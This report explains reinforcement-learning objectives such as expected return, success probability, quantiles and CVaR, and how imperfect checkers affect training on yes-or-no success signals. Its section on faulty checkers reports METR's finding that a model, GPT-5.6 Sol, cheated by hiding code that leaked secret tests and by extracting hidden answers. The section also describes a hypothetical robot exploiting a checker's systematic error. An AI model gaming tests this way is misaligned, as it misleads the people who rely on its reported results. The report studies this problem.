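# Optimizing the probability of success in reinforcement learning, compared with expected, worst-case, quantile and risk-sensitive return

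## Five things an agent can be trained to maximize

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the agent's policy picks an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses that observation to pick its next action. The agent also collects rewards, which are numbers a designer has attached to events such as finishing a job or hitting a wall.

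Designers usually train agents to maximize average total reward, but they can instead aim for the highest chance of finishing the job, the best outcome the agent can guarantee, or decent results even when a run goes badly. These aims can lead to quite different behaviour in the same environment with the same rewards, especially when there is a small chance of a terrible outcome.

### Policies, episodes and returns

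The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) set up in discrete time steps in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent observes the state s of the environment and takes an action a. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and whether it still has the parcel. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and yields a reward r, with probabilities p(s′, r | s, a) that depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto advise reading this condition, called the Markov property, as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

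A policy is the agent's rule for acting. For each state, it gives a probability to each available action. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to a final one, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects in an episode:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive later. The examples below all use γ = 1, which makes the return the plain sum of the rewards.

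Because the environment is partly random, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. Each policy therefore has a probability distribution of returns, and comparing two policies means comparing two distributions. Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that there is no canonical notion of an optimal distribution. His running example is an agent crossing a small grid with a cliff along one edge, in a wind that sends three moves in ten the wrong way. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off, and −0.01 for every step. The path along the cliff edge is quick and earns a little more when the agent reaches the goal, but the agent falls more often than on a longer detour. Which path is better depends on how much a fall matters, and the distributions alone don't determine that.

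If one policy has at least as good a chance as another of reaching every possible level of return, it is at least as good by any sensible measure. More often, each policy has the better chance at some levels, so someone has to choose a rule that turns each return distribution into a single real number. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) represents this rule as a function K. Training then means searching for the policy whose return distribution has the highest value of K, so which policy is best depends on K.

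### One delivery robot, five scores

Suppose a robot has one parcel to deliver and its designer is choosing among three policies.

- Policy A returns 100 with probability 0.96, 0 with probability 0.039 and −10,000 with probability 0.001.
- Policy B returns 80 with probability 0.92 and 0 with probability 0.08.
- Policy C never sets out and always returns 10.

Returns of 100 and 80 represent completed deliveries, zeros represent harmless failures, and −10,000 represents a disaster such as a serious accident. None of the three matches or beats another at every level of return. For instance, A has the best chance of reaching 80 or more but the worst chance of avoiding a loss.

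The expected return is the average over episodes, calculated by multiplying each possible return by its probability and adding the results. For A this is 0.96 × 100 + 0.039 × 0 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = 96 + 0 − 10 = 86. For B it is 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 0 = 73.6, and for C it is 10. A has the highest expected return even though the disaster lowers it by 10 points.

The success probability is the chance that an episode meets the task's success condition. An episode that meets it earns a success signal of 1, and any other episode earns 0. Here success means a completed delivery, so the scores are 0.96 for A, 0.92 for B and 0 for C. A designer can also count an episode as a success if its return is at or above a chosen threshold. Any threshold above 10 and no higher than 80 gives the same three scores. A's harmless failures and its disaster all earn the same signal, 0.

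The worst-case return is the lowest return a policy can produce with positive probability, however small. It is −10,000 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C.

The τ-quantile is the lowest return x for which the chance of getting x or less is at least τ. When τ = 0.1, A's quantile is 100, because the chance of 0 or less is only 0.04 and the chance of 100 or less is 1. For B, the chance of 0 or less is 0.08, which is also below 0.1, so the quantile is 80. For C it is 10. In finance, this measure is called value-at-risk. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the 0.5-quantile is the median and the 0-quantile is the minimum, or worst case.

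Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = 0.1, A's worst tenth consists of the disaster (0.001), all the harmless failures (0.039) and enough successful deliveries to fill the remaining 0.06. The average over that tenth is

(0.001 × (−10,000) + 0.039 × 0 + 0.06 × 100) / 0.1 = (−10 + 0 + 6) / 0.1 = −40.

The worst tenth of B's outcomes consists of its failures, which have probability 0.08 and return 0, plus 0.02 of successes, which return 80. B therefore scores (0 + 0.02 × 80) / 0.1 = 16, while C scores 10.

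Averaging all returns at or below the quantile, a common description of CVaR, can give the wrong answer when the quantile value itself has positive probability. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) gives the equivalent description for costs, on the condition that this probability is zero. In the delivery example it is large. All of A's returns are at or below its 0.1-quantile of 100, so this method would give their overall average, 86, instead of the correct CVaR of −40. The correct calculation counts only as much of the probability at the quantile as is needed to fill the worst tenth.

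| Score | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 86 | 73.6 | 10 | A |
| Success probability | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 | A |
| Worst-case return | −10,000 | 0 | 10 | C |
| 0.1-quantile | 100 | 80 | 10 | A |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −40 | 16 | 10 | B |

Each policy is the best one under some score. A is best by expected return, success probability and quantile, B is best by CVaR, and C, the robot that stays at home, is best by worst case. The size of the disaster counts toward A's expected return, where A's other outcomes outweigh it, but it has no effect on A's success probability or 0.1-quantile.

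For the quantile and CVaR, the choice of level matters as much as the choice of score. In the delivery example, C has the highest quantile for any τ up to 0.04, where A's quantile is 0 or worse, and A has the highest above that. CVaR at level α is the ordinary average when α is 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards 0, as Chow and colleagues note. C has the highest CVaR for α below about 0.09, B has the highest from there up to 0.38, and A has the highest beyond that.

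### Why expectation became the default

Sutton and Barto state what they call the reward hypothesis: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. That is a claim about goals, and people dispute it. Much of the appeal of expectation, though, is computational. The return from step t onwards splits into the next reward and everything after it:

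Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. So if v(s) stands for the expected return from state s under a policy π, the same split holds for v:

v(s) = Σ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation, in which the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states and rewards. The value of a state is the average immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. An algorithm can start at the end of the episode, where v is 0, and work backwards one step at a time. To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, it replaces the average over actions with the maximum.

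This saves a great deal of computation. According to Marthe, the computation needed to evaluate a policy this way is proportional to the number of steps, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of states. Policies that depend on the whole history of an episode are usually impractical, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the episode's length. They are unnecessary for maximizing expected return, because some policy that depends only on the current state and the time step is always as good as any other.

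A small addition to the delivery example shows a property of expected return that the other scores lose. On 7% of mornings the depot door jams, and the episode ends at once with a return of −50. On the other 93% the robot gets out and can follow A, B or C as before. Expected return at the start of the morning is 0.93 × 86 − 3.5 = 76.5 for A, 64.9 for B and 5.8 for C. The chance of a jam lowers all three scores but cannot change their order, because each is multiplied by 0.93 and then reduced by 3.5. An algorithm can therefore choose the best policy for after the robot gets out without knowing how likely a jam is or what return it gives.

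For the same morning, the best plan under the 0.1-quantile depends on when the quantile is calculated. Once the door has opened, A is best, with 100. At the start of the morning, there is a 0.07 chance that the door jams, and A's own failures bring the chance of a return of 0 or less to 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.04 = 0.107. That is over 0.1, so A's quantile drops to 0. B's also drops to 0, while C's is still 10, so the best plan for the whole morning is to stay in, even though going is best once the door has opened. CVaR at 0.1 also reverses its ranking of B and C. B beats C by 16 to 10 once the door has opened, but C beats B by −32 to −35 from the start. Gilbert and Weng describe the quantile criterion as not dynamically consistent, meaning that a piece of the best overall plan may not be the best plan for that piece of the problem, and backward calculation relies on dynamic consistency.

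In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that, for episodes of limited length without discounting, the only continuous objectives that backward calculation can optimize exactly are expected return and the closely related exponential utilities, (1/λ) log E[exp(λG)]. A negative λ gives extra weight to bad returns and a positive λ to good ones. Objectives that order policies in the same way count as the same objective. Tracking the entire return distribution at every step does not add any objectives to the list. Quantiles are not continuous in the sense the theorem requires, but Marthe and colleagues show that they fail a more basic condition, that mixing the same extra possibility into two options should not reverse their order. The jammed door example violates this condition. The usual solution is to augment the state with one extra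 number, such as the reward collected so far. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that this lets backward calculation optimize many more objectives, though Marthe and colleagues warn that the resulting algorithms are much more computationally demanding.

People still use other objectives because an average can hide what they care about most. García and Fernández give the example of learning to hover a helicopter, where some policies crash it. They write in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) that maximizing expected return does not necessarily prevent rare large losses. Chow and colleagues add that an expectation takes no account of errors in the model of the environment, and a probability as small as 0.001 is hard to estimate accurately. Gilbert and Weng consider a policy that will run only a few times. Policy A's expected return of 86 is a long-run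 average that hardly any operator would see over a hundred mornings. There is a 90% chance that the disaster never happens in that time, in which case A averages about 96 a morning; if it happens once, the average is about −5. Gilbert and Weng also mention businesses that care less about the average customer than about whether 99% of customers get acceptable service, which is a question about a quantile.

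A designer who fears the accident could add a larger penalty for it and keep maximizing the average. Marthe treats this method, known as reward shaping, as legitimate but prefers to leave the rewards alone and change the objective, because single-number rewards that capture a precise constraint are notoriously hard to design and may lead to unintended behaviour. Maximizing success probability can be described as either a change of objective or a change of reward. It is a different objective from maximizing the average delivery return. But the average of a signal that is always 0 or 1 is the chance of a 1, so success probability is also the expected return of an agent whose only reward is that signal, given once at the end without discounting. The Bellman equation then applies unchanged, provided that the state records whether the parcel has arrived.

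## Deciding whether a yes-or-no success signal is enough

An agent rewarded only by the success signal finds out just whether the parcel arrived in each episode. The signal leaves out everything else that went into the returns in the delivery example, such as how bad an accident was and how much a delivery was worth. This helps in some tasks, because nobody knows how to put numbers on those things, but in others those numbers matter most.

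### Putting a price on a crash

A designer who assigns −10,000 to policy A's disaster is also setting a tolerance for accidents, perhaps without noticing. Suppose that every trip ends in either a delivery worth 100 or an accident, and that staying in is worth 10, as it is for policy C. Going out then has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a serious accident is below about 0.9%, or one in about 112 trips.

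Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this kind of calculation for nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. They first compared a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash the higher return. They then worked out how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. Even under the strictest function, driving was still better for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. (One of the nine functions came from a racing game, which they exempt from real-world standards.) All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the rewards by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably.

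With a success signal, the designer only has to say whether a trip succeeded. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it hard to score trips consistently, though it is sometimes easy to tell that one trip went better than another. Checking whether the car arrived usually takes even less judgement, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many late arrivals are as bad as one crash.

The signal also doesn't depend on the scale of the returns. If a designer doubles every return, or transforms the returns in any other way that keeps their order, and changes the threshold to match, the same episodes succeed. Doubling every return doesn't change how expected return ranks the policies, but stretching one end of the scale can. If the penalty for the disaster is 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, A's expected return falls from 86 to −904 and A drops from first place to last, while its success probability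 stays at 0.96.

A third attraction of a success signal is that a policy that never tries scores zero. Policy C had the best worst-case return of the three because it never left the depot, and a large crash penalty can push training toward the same behavior. Knox and colleagues discuss the worry that an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn that it isn't safe enough to drive, and then get stuck not moving. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. An agent that trains on completed deliveries needs no such schedule, because staying in the depot earns nothing. This only works if success requires the agent to act. If the designer defines success as having no accident, C scores 1 by staying in the depot.

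### When some failures are much worse than others

Suppose all of A's harmless failures became disasters, so that the robot delivered with probability 0.96 and had a serious accident with probability 0.04. Its success probability would stay the same, but its expected return would fall from 86 to −304. An agent trained only on the success signal gets no information that could teach it to avoid the more dangerous version.

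The parked-car comparison gives a similarly awkward result. A success signal spares the designer from choosing a penalty for crashing, but it scores a crash the same as staying parked. This is still an improvement on seven of the nine reward functions, which score the crash higher. With equal scores, any chance of arriving makes driving better than staying parked, however likely a crash is.

The objection matters little when one failed attempt is about as bad as another, as is usually the case when a program writes code in an isolated test environment. When failures do differ, the designer can record accidents as a separate yes-or-no outcome and limit their probability. A limit of one accident in 10,000 trips rules out A, which has one in 1,000, and B then has the highest success probability of the remaining policies. Someone still has to choose the limit, but people already discuss safety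 in these terms. Knox and colleagues mention miles per collision and miles per fatality as measures for self-driving cars. But even a robot with no accidents needs about 30,000 trips before its operator can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below one in 10,000.

The single yes-or-no signal leaves out the information about the disaster, so replacing its average with a more cautious score, such as CVaR, can't recover it.

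### The other objectives on a 0/1 signal

Let p be the probability of success. The signal is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so p determines its whole distribution, and every score from the first section is a function of p.

The τ-quantile is 0 if the chance of failure, 1 − p, is at least τ, and 1 if it is below τ.

For CVaR at level α, failures fill the worst fraction α of episodes first. If 1 − p is at least α, there is no room for any successes and the average is 0. Otherwise successes fill the remaining α − (1 − p), and the average is

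(α − (1 − p)) / α = 1 − (1 − p)/α.

Both cases together give max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α). The worst case is 1 only if p = 1, since any chance of failure makes the lowest possible signal 0.

| Score of the success signal | As a function of p | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | p | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.1-quantile | 1 if 1 − p < 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/0.1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
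| Worst case | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these functions decreases as p increases. For a single task, they can tie policies with different success probabilities, but they can't rank the policy with the lower probability higher. On a 0/1 signal, the exponential utilities from the first section equal (1/λ) log(1 + p(e^λ − 1)). This strictly increases with p whether λ is positive or negative, so risk-averse and risk-seeking settings rank policies identically.

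CVaR at 0.1 of the delivery returns is 16 for B and −40 for A, so B ranks higher. On the success signal, A ranks higher, with 0.6 to B's 0.2, because A's return of −10,000 counts as 0, like any other failure. A designer who wants CVaR to reflect the size of a disaster has to apply it to the returns before converting them into successes and failures.

The ties are also inconvenient for training. CVaR at 0.1 of the success signal is 0 for every policy that succeeds at most 90% of the time, so an agent's score stays at 0 as its success rate improves from 20% to 80%. The quantile jumps once and is flat everywhere else, whereas success probability rises with any increase in how often the agent succeeds.

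With several tasks, the ranking of policies can depend on the objective. Suppose one policy succeeds 95% of the time on an easy route and 50% on a hard one, while another succeeds 80% of the time on both. The second has the higher average success probability, 0.8 against 0.725. But if the designer calculates CVaR at level 0.1 for each route and then averages, the first scores 0.25 and the second 0. A robust objective can also change the ranking, because each policy has a success probability for each model of the environment instead of a single p.

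### When some successes are better than others

A yes-or-no signal also loses detail above the threshold. An agent that has learned to deliver for a return of 80 gets no additional reward for finding a way to deliver for 100.

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on object localization, in which a model predicts a box around the main object in a photograph. The natural score is the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes, defined as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They trained one model on this continuous score, one on a signal of 1 for overlap above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and one on the same kind of signal with a threshold of 0.75. All three models used the paper's training objective, which averages the logarithm of the chance of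 exceeding each possible threshold and becomes the logarithm of the success probability when the reward is 0 or 1. The models therefore differed only in their rewards. The table gives the approximate share of new photographs on which each model's best guess met three standards.

| Reward in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for overlap above 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
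| 1 for overlap above 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Continuous overlap | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The model trained with the 0.5 threshold was as good as the others at finding the object's rough location but much worse at finding its precise location. More attempts per photograph during training did not close the gap, because every answer that passes the threshold gets the same reward, however many attempts the model makes.

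When the test used the 0.75 threshold, training on that threshold worked as well as training on the continuous score (middle column). The continuous score did at least as well in every column. If a task has a single standard, and beating it by more is worth nothing, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either signal. However, the continuous score here was overlap, which is unusually easy to compute and hard to dispute. The case for a success signal is stronger in tasks like driving, where a continuous score would depend on disputed values for different outcomes. The experiment also covered only one task, with no disasters in it, and the researchers were testing their own method.

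Raising the threshold partly solves the problem, but it also makes successes rarer. Ramasubramanian and colleagues point out that exact success may be rare or unattainable, in which case the agent has few or no successes to learn from.

### Choosing a threshold or drawing the label at random

When success has an obvious meaning, such as a delivered parcel, the designer doesn't need to choose a threshold. When the designer uses a threshold to turn a numerical return into success or failure, the choice of threshold can change which policy ranks first. In the delivery example, a threshold of 50 gives the same scores as counting completed deliveries. A threshold of 90 leaves A at 0.96 but reduces B to 0, because B's deliveries are worth only 80. At a threshold of 5, C is the best policy, with a success probability of 1. At a threshold of 0, B and C tie at 1 and A scores 0.999.

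Expected return uses all of these thresholds at once, while a success signal with a threshold of 50 uses only one. Ramasubramanian and colleagues use the identity that, for a reward between 0 and 1, the average reward equals the chance of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The same calculation works on the original scale. B has a 0.92 chance of exceeding any level from 0 up to 80, so its expected return is 0.92 × 80 = 73.6. For A, the calculation has to start at −10,000. A has a 0.999 chance of exceeding any level from there up to 0 and a 0.96 chance of exceeding any level from 0 up to 100, so its expected return is −10,000 + 0.999 × 10,000 + 0.96 × 100 = 86. A's 0.001 chance of returning −10,000 has little effect at any one threshold, but over a range of 10,000 it reduces its expected return by 10.

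There is a way to make a return binary without changing the objective. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, rescales the return to lie between 0 and 1 and then draws a label at random, which is 1 with probability equal to the rescaled return. An episode with a rescaled return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. If Y is the rescaled return and R the label, the chance that R = 1 is the average of Y over all episodes:

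P(R = 1) = E[Y].

The policy most likely to receive a label of 1 therefore also has the highest expected return. Russo calls these labels faithful binary rewards.

In the delivery example, returns range from −10,000 to 100, so the rescaled return is (G + 10,000) / 10,100. A disaster always gets a 0 and a return of 100 always gets a 1. A harmless failure gets a 1 about 99% of the time, because its return is much closer to 100 than to −10,000. The chance of a 1 is 0.9986 for A, 0.9974 for B and 0.9911 for C, so they rank in the same order as by expected return.

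With these labels, someone again has to choose a return for the disaster, here −10,000, before the returns can be rescaled. Avoiding that choice was what made a success signal attractive. The label also no longer means that the parcel arrived, and the random draw adds noise. For the gap between A and B to be twice its standard error, each policy needs roughly 280 episodes if the label records a completed delivery, 2,700 with the original returns and 10,600 with random labels. Russo uses the random labels as an analytical tool to extend results about success and failure to ordinary returns.

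He studies success conditioning, a method that collects episodes, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. He proves that the ratio of the improvement from threshold labels to the improvement from faithful labels is the product of two quantities. The first is how much more the actions' success rates vary, relative to their average, under the threshold than under faithful labels. The second is the correlation between how good the actions look under the threshold and how good they really are. A threshold therefore improves the policy more than faithful labels do if the greater variation outweighs any loss of correlation.

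Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 actions. One is steady, with rewards mostly close to their average of 0.9. The other 99 are erratic, with rewards that average 0.5 but tend to fall near 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the steady action succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, so imitating successes quickly shifts the policy toward the steady action. At 0.99, the steady action succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%, so imitating successes makes the policy worse by the original measure. A moderately high threshold did beat the faithful labels in this example. In a task with several steps, a threshold can also encourage the policy to gamble late in the episode to reach it.

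The right method depends on whether the threshold is the real standard. If it is, the volatile action at 0.99 is correct, and training on the faithful labels optimizes the wrong objective. If the threshold is only a convenient way to sort good episodes from bad, the designer should check the resulting policy against the return it was supposed to improve.

### When the checker is wrong

So far, this report has assumed that the success signal is always correct. In practice, a program, a person or another model has to check each episode, and may pass a failure or reject a success. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that compares text character by character, which could reject 1/e² − 1/6 when the answer key has the equal expression (6 − e²)/(6e²). According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under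 Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), fixed rules of this kind often reject correct answers in mathematics, while language models acting as judges tend to accept wrong ones.

Random errors do less harm than one might expect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a checker that passes a real success with probability t and a failure with probability f. A policy with success probability p then earns a 1 with probability

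f + (t − f)p.

This is a straight line in p, so as long as t is greater than f, a policy that succeeds more often also passes the checker more often. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, A, B and C score 0.866, 0.832 and 0.05, which is the correct order with slightly smaller gaps. If t equals f, the signal carries no information, and if t is less than f, the order reverses. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by adding artificial errors while they trained a small language model to write Python programs. Accuracy improved when t was greater than f and got worse when t was less than f. In their mathematical model, errors slow learning but don't change the end result as long as t is greater than f.

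Plesner and colleagues found similar tolerance in a larger Python experiment, where the reward was mainly the share of three tests that a program passed. Their training method compares several attempts at the same problem, and in the main experiment they sometimes reversed every test result for the whole group of attempts. With reversals up to 20% of the time, average performance stayed within one percentage point of training without errors, although the 95% interval at 20% was wider, from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%. Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild kind of error because it only reverses the direction of the training update, so at a 20% rate the update is still, on average, three fifths of the correct one. When they instead reversed individual test results 10% of the time, the best score was about 0.85, compared with 0.89 for whole-group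 reversals at the same rate, though the lower figure comes from only two training runs.

All of these errors are random, and Plesner and colleagues redrew theirs each time a problem came up. A real checker may make the same mistake every time, and an agent can learn to produce that mistake. For example, a delivery robot might bring half its parcels to the right address and leave the rest in a nearby doorway, where the checker's camera wrongly passes them 98% of the time. With t still at 0.9, this robot earns a 1 in 94% of episodes, compared with 86.6% for A, even though its true success probability is 0.5. The straight-line argument fails here because f is no longer the same for every policy.

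Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a larger model as the checker and 0.704 with a smaller one. These are single training runs, and the two checkers differed both in how often they were wrong and in the pattern of their mistakes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two differences. It does show that training that tolerates random reversals doesn't necessarily tolerate a weak checker's mistakes.

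Even tests written by programmers can often be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming problems, which experienced engineers had already screened for faulty tests. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because the audited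 problems were harder for the model, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the set.

Some models passed such tests anyway. One problem required a parameter called edit_only but didn't clearly specify it, and GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. A pass could therefore reflect memory as well as programming skill.

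OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests rejected correct programs, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, and an automated review found them in 4.1%.

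The effect of deliberate exploitation is clearest in an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by the research organization METR. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depends on which attempts count as successes. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

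METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then have no data. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. All three come from the same set of attempts by the same model and differ only in the rule for success. The wrong rule in an evaluation produces a misleading number that someone can recalculate later, but counting cheating as success during training would also reward the model for cheating more.

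## Computing the policy most likely to reach a target

If a designer knows the probabilities that govern an environment, or can simulate them, an algorithm can compute the policy most likely to succeed. The difficulty depends on what counts as success. If success means reaching a particular state, the ordinary Bellman equation is enough, but if it means collecting a return of at least some target ρ, the policy must also depend on how much return is still needed.

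### Reaching a goal state

Suppose an episode succeeds, and ends, when the agent enters a goal state. With a reward of 1 on entry, 0 on every other step and no discount, expected return again equals success probability, a standard result that *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states for problems of this kind. Let v(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 at the goal, and everywhere else

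v(s) = max Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the maximum runs over the available actions. The best policy needs neither memory nor randomness, as Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) note in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*. It can take one fixed action in each state.

A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal, such as a flat battery halfway along a route, so its value is 0. An episode that enters a dead end never reaches the goal, so its time to the goal is infinite. If every policy has some chance of hitting a dead end, every policy has an infinite average time to the goal. The more familiar aim of minimizing that average then can't rank the policies, but maximizing the probability of success still can.

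Many tasks also have states that count as failure as soon as the agent enters them. In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) study an agent that tries to reach a target set before it leaves a safe region. Their examples include an aircraft that must reach its destination without a collision and an investor who wants to reach a target level of wealth without first falling below a minimum. The equation is the same as before, with v = 1 in the target set and v = 0 outside the safe region. They prove that one fixed action per state is again optimal if some continuity conditions hold and every policy that ignores the past eventually reaches either the target or failure. The result also covers states that include continuous quantities such as position and speed.

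That last condition matters because an agent without a discount can put things off forever. Suppose a robot in its depot can either set out, and arrive with probability 0.96, or wait and face the same choice again. The equation for the depot is v = max(v, 0.96), and any number from 0.96 to 1 solves it. The correct answer is the smallest solution, which an algorithm finds by starting v at 0 everywhere except the goal and applying the equation repeatedly. Even with the correct v, waiting and leaving both have value 0.96, but a robot that always waits never arrives. Chatterjee and colleagues call a policy thrifty if its actions never lower the expected value. To be optimal, it must also be equalizing, which rules out putting off a good chance of success forever.

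A discount discourages waiting, but it also changes the objective. Arriving on step T is worth γ^(T−1) instead of 1, so the agent maximizes a mixture of success and speed. Suppose deliveries under policy B always take the same number of steps, and deliveries under A always take five more. With γ = 0.99, A's success probability of 0.96 is multiplied by 0.99⁵ relative to B's, which gives about 0.913. This is below B's 0.92, so B ranks higher even though it delivers less often. The discount has the same effect as a 1% chance, after each step, that the episode ends in failure. If the robot faces such a risk, the discounted objective is the right one. Otherwise the designer should leave out the discount and discourage waiting another way, such as by limiting the number of steps.

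### Keeping track of the return still needed

In other tasks, success means a good enough total, such as meeting a sales target, reaching a minimum score or finishing a journey within a time limit. Maximizing the average can then be the wrong approach. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) give the example of someone who doesn't want to be late and may do better to walk than to wait for a bus, even if the bus is faster on average.

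A policy that depends only on the current state can also be suboptimal. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, show this with a two-step episode in which the agent needs a total of at least 0. The first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent can take a certain 0 or gamble on an even chance of +1 or −2. Always taking the 0 and always gambling each succeed half the time, but taking the 0 after a +1 and gambling after a −1 succeeds 75% of the time. The agent is in the same state in both cases, so it must use the reward so far to choose between them.

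The solution is to add the return still needed to the state. Let q(s, ρ) be the highest probability, over all policies, that the return from state s onwards is at least ρ. If the next step gives a reward r, the return is r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state. This is at least ρ exactly when G′ is at least (ρ − r)/γ. Therefore

q(s, ρ) = max Σ p(s′, r | s, a) q(s′, (ρ − r)/γ),

and when the episode ends, q is 1 if the remaining target is at most 0 and 0 otherwise. The division by γ makes up for the lower worth of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, for instance, an agent that is 9 short now needs a reward of 10 on the next step. If rewards are never negative, the algorithm can count a success as soon as the remaining target falls to 0. If they can be negative, it has to wait for the end, because a later loss could undo the success.

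The pair (s, ρ) is an augmented state, and meeting the target means ending in one of a certain set of augmented states. This is the goal-reaching problem again, so backward calculation works. Xu and Mannor prove that remembering anything else about the episode doesn't help. Randomizing doesn't help either. A randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic policies, and its success probability is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them succeeds with at least that probability.

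Suppose an agent has two moves left and no discount. "Safe" adds 4 for certain, while "gamble" adds 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The algorithm starts with the last move. If the agent needs 4 or less, safe is certain to succeed. If it needs more than 4 and at most 10, only gamble can succeed, with probability 0.3. If it needs more than 10, neither action can succeed.

One move earlier, with a target of 8, safe leaves 4 to collect, which is certain, so q = 1. Gamble succeeds with probability 0.3, and if it fails, the agent still needs 8 and has to gamble again, so q = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. Safe is therefore better. With a target of 10, safe leaves 6 to collect and the agent succeeds with probability 0.3, while gamble again gives 0.51. Raising the target from 8 to 10 changes the best policy from never gambling to gambling until it succeeds.

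| Target with two moves left | Best first move | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | either | 1 |
| above 4, up to 8 | safe | 1 |
| above 8, up to 10 | gamble | 0.51 |
| above 10, up to 14 | either | 0.3 |
| above 14, up to 20 | gamble | 0.09 |
| above 20 | either | 0 |

One calculation gives the success probability for every target, so a designer who hasn't settled on a target can see how much a higher one would reduce the probability of success. One method for optimizing quantiles is based on reading the table in reverse, from a required probability to the highest target that achieves it.

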